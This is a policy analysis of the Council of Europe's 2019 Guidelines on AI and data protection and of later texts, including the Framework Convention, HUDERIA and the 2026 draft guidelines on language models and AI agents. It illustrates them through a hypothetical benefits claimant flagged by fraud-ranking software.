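Some evidence also goes against Mantelero's worry about excessive trust. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judging, found no sign that judges rely on it too much. In the first randomised field trial, judges followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. But judges are more independent than benefit officers, and much of Mantelero's argument concerns subordinates.

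The city still needs officers who can disagree with the ranking, because Marta's right to have her views considered means little if nobody can act on them. It could assign flagged claims to officers at random, compare how often different officers clear them, and count how often a claimant's documents change the result. Officers should give a short written reason whether or not they follow the ranking, since agreeing is easier if only disagreement requires a form. Written reasons might also improve decisions. When Swedish caseworkers recorded a high chance of finding work as their reason for letting someone search alone, the employment rate was 6.8 percentage points above the 55.6% that Rambjer would expect from random assignment. But only 47 caseworkers gave that reason, and they may not be typical.

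### Objecting, opting out and debating

Marta might not want the city to rank her at all. Article 9 lets people object to processing on grounds relating to their situation, unless the controller demonstrates legitimate grounds that override their interests or rights. The city would cite its duty to prevent fraud and would probably win. Marta would have a better case if she objected only to the software flagging her again next month for the same seasonal income after an officer has cleared her.

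Paragraph II.12 adds a right to object to processing based on technologies that influence people's "opinions and personal development". It might help a teenager whose video app chooses each clip based on what they watched before, though it wouldn't help Marta. The October draft had no such right. The November draft let people object to the technologies themselves, and the final text limits this to the data processing, which fits the treaty better. The right's scope is unclear, though, because anything that selects information for people, including a search engine, can influence their opinions. The paragraph also omits the treaty's balancing test, so it is unclear when a company could refuse an objection.

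A right to object is more useful if people have another service to switch to. Mantelero's report supports a "zero option", a right to an AI-free version of a device or service. Under the October draft, developers were expected to provide alternatives whenever this was "technically feasible". Paragraph II.9 of the final Guidelines only encourages developers, manufacturers and service providers to offer "feasible alternatives", in order to enhance users' trust. Without "technically", a vendor can also argue that an alternative would cost too much.

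A right of appeal may do little to build trust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and the United Kingdom about AI in welfare decisions. Benefit recipients were more sceptical than other people, and a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly. The city should offer Marta an appeal because the software may be wrong about her, whether or not the appeal makes her trust it.

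Opting out of fraud checks is difficult in any case. The city could offer random selection to anyone who declines the ranking. At the present rate of 2,000 in 40,000, they would have a 5% chance of being checked. But anyone who expected a high score, honest or not, would benefit from opting out, and the software would lose much of its value. Checking these people more often would penalise them for their choice. A review by an officer who hasn't seen her rank would be more practical for Marta.

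Paragraph I.6 recommends "meaningful control by data subjects" over processing and its effects on individuals and society. The November draft said AI applications "must" give "users" control over the purposes of processing. The officer is the user of fraud software, so the change to "data subjects" helps Marta. But I.6 also replaces "must" with a weaker verb and no longer explicitly mentions control over purposes. Paragraph II.9 still refers to "users", so read literally, it protects the officer's choice rather than Marta's.

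Communities lost more, because the October draft gave individuals and communities a right "to freely decide" what role AI should play in decisions affecting whole groups. From November onwards, the text offered them only involvement in a debate, now in paragraph III.8. The city could hold a public meeting, hear that most residents oppose the software and buy it anyway. The Committee had some reason for caution, since the October wording didn't specify who belongs to a community or how it should decide. A citywide vote might well favour closer checks on benefit claimants, who are a minority. Still, the Guidelines could have recommended that public bodies publish a reasoned reply to objections, which would have given the debate some effect without creating a veto.

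### Watching for harm

Marta sends in her payslips and an officer clears her after three weeks. The software may have flagged many others for the same reason. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 claims belong to seasonal workers, and officers clear 285 of those (95%) and 1,190 of the other 1,700 (70%). No single claimant could discover this difference in clearance rates.

Algorithm vigilance is meant to find such patterns. Mantelero modelled it on drug safety monitoring, which exists because trials are often too small or too short to reveal rare side effects. After a drug goes on sale, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected harm, specialists look for patterns across the reports, and regulators can issue warnings, restrict the drug or withdraw it. Mantelero wants similarly quick reactions to dangerous AI, and his report gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. In 2016, Twitter users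 took less than a day to teach it to post racist messages.

A footnote in the final text describes vigilance as accountability, awareness and risk management throughout a system's life. It refers to the *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) from an international conference of privacy commissioners. The declaration is dated six days after the Committee's first draft, and authorities from over 15 countries adopted it, according to Digital Watch's *Data protection and privacy commissioners adopt declaration on ethics and AI*.

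The Committee changed its mind about who should be responsible for vigilance. Under the October draft, both supervisory authorities and controllers would have adopted forms of vigilance. The November draft assigned the task to controllers and encouraged authorities to develop programmes for applications with a significant impact on rights. Paragraph II.10 of the final text makes developers, manufacturers and service providers responsible, and under paragraph III.3 authorities should have "sufficient resources to support and monitor" the industry's programmes.

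Involving industry makes sense because a vendor that supplies 20 cities can compare their results and correct a fault in all of them, while a small authority could never follow every system itself. But the vendor in this example never handles the city's claims, so it won't know that officers cleared 285 seasonal workers unless the city sends it the figures. Paragraph II.10 mentions the accountability of "all relevant stakeholders", which could include the city, but gives controllers no task. The contract should require the city to send regular counts of flagged, cleared and confirmed cases for each group, without names.

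The Guidelines lack most of what makes drug monitoring effective. They don't define which harms are serious enough to report, to whom a vendor should report them or by when, and they set no penalty for ignoring a problem. A vendor could quietly correct the model for Marta's city and leave its other customers with the faulty version. The Guidelines also contain no duty to switch a system off. Mantelero's report cites a proposal to oblige institutions to terminate an AI system when human control is no longer possible, but the Committee did not adopt it. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), on AI in public benefits, describes human oversight as "actual power to intercede", including by modifying, suspending or ending a system's use. If the city wants this power over software it has bought, it should write that into the contract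 too.

Authorities have a limited role under paragraph III.3. They monitor a vendor's programme rather than examine the system itself, so an authority could approve a well-documented programme without ever seeing how seasonal workers fare under the system. Convention 108+ separately gives authorities powers to investigate and to act on breaches of the treaty. It also entitles people to an authority's assistance whatever their nationality or residence, which would matter if Marta had gone home to another country for the winter.

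The ranking in her case may also discriminate indirectly against migrants if they make up most of the city's seasonal workers, and a separate equality body may be responsible for that. Paragraph III.6 encourages data protection authorities to cooperate with anti-discrimination, consumer protection, competition, media and sector regulators. It leaves open who should lead a joint case and whether the bodies may exchange files. The bodies should settle this in advance, because confidentiality rules could otherwise prevent the equality body from seeing the figures that the data protection authority has obtained.

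## How later Council of Europe texts on AI took up the Guidelines

The 2019 Guidelines had no rule for stopping a dangerous project, gave little advice to organisations that buy AI systems, and were not binding. The Council of Europe has since worked on these problems. Its member governments negotiated general rules on AI, including a treaty, while the Committee continued to write guidance on data protection.

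Many of the later texts resemble the Guidelines, but resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence, because Convention 108+ already requires risk assessment and most AI policies of the period share the same principles. A citation or a shared author is better evidence.

### General rules on AI

In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, set up an ad hoc committee on AI, known as CAHAI, to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. CAHAI's feasibility study of December 2020 includes the Guidelines in its survey of existing work on data protection. Mantelero also links the Guidelines to CAHAI, having written the analysis of binding international instruments for *Towards Regulation of AI Systems*, a volume of expert studies prepared for the committee.

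The study treated the Guidelines as part of its starting point. It found gaps in existing law and recommended a combination of binding and non-binding instruments. Data protection law could not have filled all the gaps, because it covers only the processing of personal data. If a city used AI to plan bus routes from anonymous passenger counts and left a poor district without service, Convention 108 would not apply.

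Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1, which the Committee of Ministers adopted in April 2020, covers the effects of algorithmic systems on human rights, whether or not the systems use personal data. Much like the Guidelines, it has sections on precautionary measures, and it calls for human rights impact assessments. But a separate expert committee began drafting it in 2018, so the two texts may have developed in parallel. The recommendation is also firmer than the Guidelines, stating that public authorities should not use a system if an assessment finds significant risks to human rights that cannot be mitigated.

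The Framework Convention on AI turned some of these ideas into obligations for states. The Council of Europe (2024) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and ten parties signed that day, including the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, a far lower threshold than the one that has delayed Convention 108+.

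Article 11 of the new treaty has two short clauses on privacy. States must protect people's privacy and personal data throughout the life of AI systems, including through existing laws and standards, and must provide effective safeguards. The preamble mentions Convention 108, but the treaty does not cite the Guidelines. Article 11 gives no guidance on how much training data is too much, so answering that question still requires data protection law.

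Article 16, on risk management, is closer to the Guidelines. It requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must apply repeatedly over a system's life, include monitoring and documentation, and consider the views of people whose rights may be affected. The Guidelines recommended much of this in 2019, though Article 10 of Convention 108+ and other AI frameworks could equally have been the model. Article 16 also requires states to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, an option the Guidelines do not include.

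The treaty is weakest in how it treats companies. It covers public authorities and private firms acting on their behalf, so it would cover the city in the benefits example. For other private firms, each state may choose to apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". A bank that ranks borrowers with similar software could therefore face different rules in different countries. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis named after the treaty, reviews the negotiation documents and concludes that the level of protection fell during the talks. Even so, a state that ratifies the treaty accepts binding duties.

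HUDERIA is the non-binding method for assessing AI risks that accompanies the treaty. The treaty's drafting committee adopted it in November 2024, building on work the Alan Turing Institute in London had done for CAHAI. An assessor first analyses the context in which the system will operate, then consults the people it may affect, assesses the likely impacts and draws up a mitigation plan. The assessor considers how serious an impact would be, how many people it would reach, how probable it is and whether it is reversible. In Marta's case, an eviction would be harder to reverse than the loss of a month's benefit, which the city can repay.

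HUDERIA gives officials much more guidance than the 2019 Guidelines do. Its broad scope and emphasis on consultation resemble Mantelero's model, but its documented origin is the Turing Institute's work.

The general AI rules now have their own committee, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET). According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), a senior Council of Europe official called CDNET the custodian of the Framework Convention at the committee's first meeting in April 2026. Council of Europe records show that in June the Convention 108 Committee asked its secretariat to look for ways to cooperate with CDNET and several other committees. CDNET and the Convention 108 Committee will need to coordinate, because a city that buys an AI system could otherwise receive two sets of instructions for one assessment.

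### Firmer rules for particular technologies

The Committee's guidelines on facial recognition, adopted on 28 January 2021, are closer to the 2019 text. The same committee wrote both and again addressed "developers, manufacturers and service providers". It added a part, missing from the 2019 Guidelines, for organisations that use the technology.

The guidelines on facial recognition are also stricter. They call for a ban on using the technology solely to determine characteristics such as a person's skin colour, religion or health, unless the law provides appropriate safeguards. They also call for a ban on systems that are supposed to detect emotions from faces in areas such as hiring, insurance and education. The narrower subject probably made this easier, since governments don't need to agree on a rule for all AI to agree that an employer shouldn't reject an applicant for looking nervous.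 This supports Mantelero's argument that some sectors need separate treatment.

In November 2021 the Committee of Ministers adopted Recommendation CM/Rec(2021)8 on profiling, which replaced a 2010 text and introduced a category of high-risk profiling. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their reliability or behaviour. This definition clearly covers what the city's software does to Marta, whereas the 2019 notice rule applies only if she interacts with an AI application. As with facial recognition, the strongest link to the Guidelines is that the Consultative Committee of Convention 108 drafted both texts.

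### The drafts on language models

The Committee's next project on AI concerned large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Like the 2019 Guidelines, it started with an expert report. In *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Barberá and Popa-Fabre (2025) present the opinions as their own, as Mantelero had, but their report's status is clearer because the Committee endorsed it at its June 2025 meeting, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee of Convention 108* (2025).

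The report describes risks that the 2019 text hardly mentions. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, one example is a German journalist who had covered criminal trials for years. Microsoft's Bing Copilot falsely connected him with the crimes because his name often appeared near them in the training text. The report also cites research on memorisation, which found that a model reproduces a passage that appeared ten times in its training data about 1,000 times more often than one that appeared once. Data minimisation therefore has to address duplicates as well as the choice of sources.

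Barberá and Popa-Fabre also interviewed organisations that build, test, use or regulate these systems. Several began fixing risks without first estimating how likely or serious they were. Most participants asked for anonymity and only six agreed to be named, so it is hard to judge how typical the group is.

The draft guidelines on privacy and data protection developed slowly. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe released draft guidelines on privacy and data protection* dates the first release to 2 September 2025. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* of 10 October 2025 was an outline, and the version of 25 February 2026 was an annotated outline. Most of the analysis first appeared in the version of 12 May 2026. A revised draft of more than 30 pages followed on 26 August.

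PPC Land thought the Committee was heading towards adopting the LLM draft at its plenary of 18–20 November 2026, but noted that the agenda set no firm date for adoption. In June, the Council of Europe had planned only "further discussions" of the draft at that meeting, where it aimed to adopt a separate text on neuroscience.

The main text of the May draft doesn't name the 2019 Guidelines. It refers only to the Committee's "previous work" on data protection and AI, which would include them. The draft does adapt a diagram from *AI Privacy Risks and Mitigations in LLMs* (2025), a report Barberá also wrote, for the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities. It also refers repeatedly to the Framework Convention and HUDERIA, so the general AI rules have begun to shape the data protection guidance.

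### Four steps and two levels

Suppose the city now wants an LLM-based assistant to answer claimants' emails and look up their records. The drafts' method has four steps, already named in the 2025 outline. The May version explains them:

1. Identify the risks at each stage of the system's life. The model may have memorised personal details during training, and the assistant may later store what claimants write about their health.
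2. Assess the model and the finished system separately, and work out who is responsible for what.
3. Mitigate the risks with measures that match their nature, likelihood and severity.
4. Monitor the risks that remain and any new ones that appear in use.

The steps resemble the risk process in the Committee's 2017 guidelines on big data, and the last step is close to algorithm vigilance. The May draft bases the method on Article 10(2) of Convention 108+, and the 2019 Guidelines refer developers to the same provision. This shared legal basis could explain the similarity without any borrowing.

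The main new idea in the second step is that an LLM is only one part of an LLM-based system, which may also include instructions, stored conversations, databases and other software. The May draft lists memorised data, invented facts about people and learned bias as model-level risks. System-level risks include leaks between applications, long-term profiling through stored conversations, and poor controls for users. The city could use the same model to answer questions about opening hours and to search claimants' files, but searching the files would need much stronger safeguards.

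Paragraph II.5 of the 2019 Guidelines warned against moving a model to a new context. The 2026 drafts go further by addressing how data moves through the system. Under the August version, an organisation can't assume that it processes no personal data merely because none appears in the question or the answer. For example, if someone asks "Am I still eligible?", an assistant could search their income records before answering "Yes".

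The May draft also addresses two problems that the 2019 text did not. It acknowledges the conflict between minimising data and detecting discrimination, and calls for a documented assessment of such trade-offs. It warns that synthetic data, which the Guidelines suggested using, may still reveal real people when combined with other information.

### Rules for AI agents

An AI agent chooses a sequence of steps and carries them out using other software. In the benefits example, an agent might read Marta's email, compare it with her file and suspend her payments. The 2019 Guidelines have no specific rules for AI agents, but according to PPC Land, the August draft has a section on them.

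Calling a system an "agent" doesn't change who its controller is. The controller should keep an inventory of every model, tool, data flow and memory store in the system. It should limit the agent's access to what the task requires, make that access easy to withdraw, and keep permission to read data separate from permission to change, send or delete it. Before the agent takes an action with significant or irreversible effects, a person with real authority to stop the action should review it. Long-term memory should be off by default unless the system needs it for a specified purpose and the controller has reduced the risk.

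The limits on access are probably the most useful of these rules, because they work even when nobody is paying attention. An agent that can only read Marta's file can't stop her rent money. Human review is less reliable. If the agent proposes 50 suspensions a day and an officer spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take more than eight hours. The August draft rightly calls for a reviewer who can overrule the agent, but the city also has to give that person enough time.

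Another rule in the August draft affects the right to know the reasoning behind a decision. Some models write out intermediate steps before answering. Under the draft, these steps are not a reliable audit record, and sending them to Marta would not be enough on its own to satisfy the treaty's rule on explaining the reasoning. The city would need its own record of which data the agent used and what it did.

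### When the answer is no

The May draft departs most clearly from the 2019 Guidelines in its treatment of projects that fail their risk assessment. Under the draft, an assessment does not make processing legitimate, and some data sources, design choices or uses may be incompatible with Convention 108+ whatever safeguards the controller adds. Such processing "should not be initiated". If it has already begun, the controller should suspend it, end it, redesign it substantially or exclude it from the intended use.

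This passage adds little legally, since a controller bound by Convention 108+ already has no right to process data in breach of it, but it is more useful in practice. An official who has spent six months on an assessment may feel that the only question left is which safeguards to buy, and could cite the passage to a manager who wants to launch anyway.

However, the draft is inconsistent. Under a later passage on Article 10, a project whose risks the controller can't adequately prevent or reduce "may need to be" modified, restricted, suspended or abandoned, which leaves much more room to continue. The May text also doesn't set a threshold for an unacceptable risk, and the controller initially judges its own project. The 2020 recommendation is simpler for public bodies, because a significant risk that can't be mitigated is enough to rule a system out.

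The table compares the 2019 Guidelines with the 2026 drafts.

| Question | 2019 Guidelines | 2026 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Who is addressed? | Developers, manufacturers, service providers, legislators and policy makers | May: also organisations that deploy systems, auditors, users, civil society and supervisory authorities. August: separate recommendations for controllers, processors and policy makers |
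| What is assessed? | Possible harm to human rights from AI applications | May: the model and the wider system. August: tests of the complete deployed system, beyond the model alone |
| When? | During design, with continued vigilance in use | May: before processing and throughout the system's life. August: tests before launch and after significant changes, with risks considered up to decommissioning |
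| What follows from a bad result? | Prevention and mitigation, with no instruction to stop | May: mitigation, redesign, suspension or not starting at all |

The change of audience between May and August could matter. Recommendations addressed to controllers and processors are easier to link to the treaty's duties, and they would give the city the clear instructions it lacked in 2019. But a final text written for those two roles would need to keep the 2019 advice to suppliers that never handle the buyer's data.

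### Criticism and revision

The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Council of Europe draft LLM guidelines* (2026) describes the May draft as a "structured warning" that many familiar design choices fit poorly with data protection principles. The firm meant this as a description, but it also points to a weakness, because the draft explains the dangers of LLMs at length and gives few instructions. The text stops after its third section, and the sections on what each type of organisation should do and how to put the method into practice appear only in the table of contents. Delegations had until 25 June to comment on the draft.

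The August draft addresses much of this objection through its separate recommendations and its rules for agents. It also adds significant modification and decommissioning to the list of stages in a system's life, which in the May version ended with users' interaction with the system. The city would therefore have to withdraw an agent's access to city records when it retires the agent. The timing suggests that delegations' comments influenced these changes, though it doesn't show who asked for them.

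Some of the evidence in the May draft is too weak to support its conclusions. The draft warns of "predictive data-caging", in which a system keeps predicting and nudging a person until their past behaviour limits what they see and do next. This warning recalls the right in the 2019 Guidelines to object to technologies that influence opinions and personal development. As evidence, the draft cites research in which combining several types of data improved predictions of purchases in Walmart's sports category by 43.09%. This result does not show that shoppers lost control over their choices. The concern is reasonable, but the Committee would need studies of how people behave under such systems to support it.

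Barberá and Popa-Fabre recommended piloting the risk framework with regulators, developers and civil society groups. When PPC Land reported on the August draft in September 2026, no pilot had been scheduled. A trial in even one benefits office could show whether officials can separate model risks from system risks when the supplier won't disclose the model's training data.
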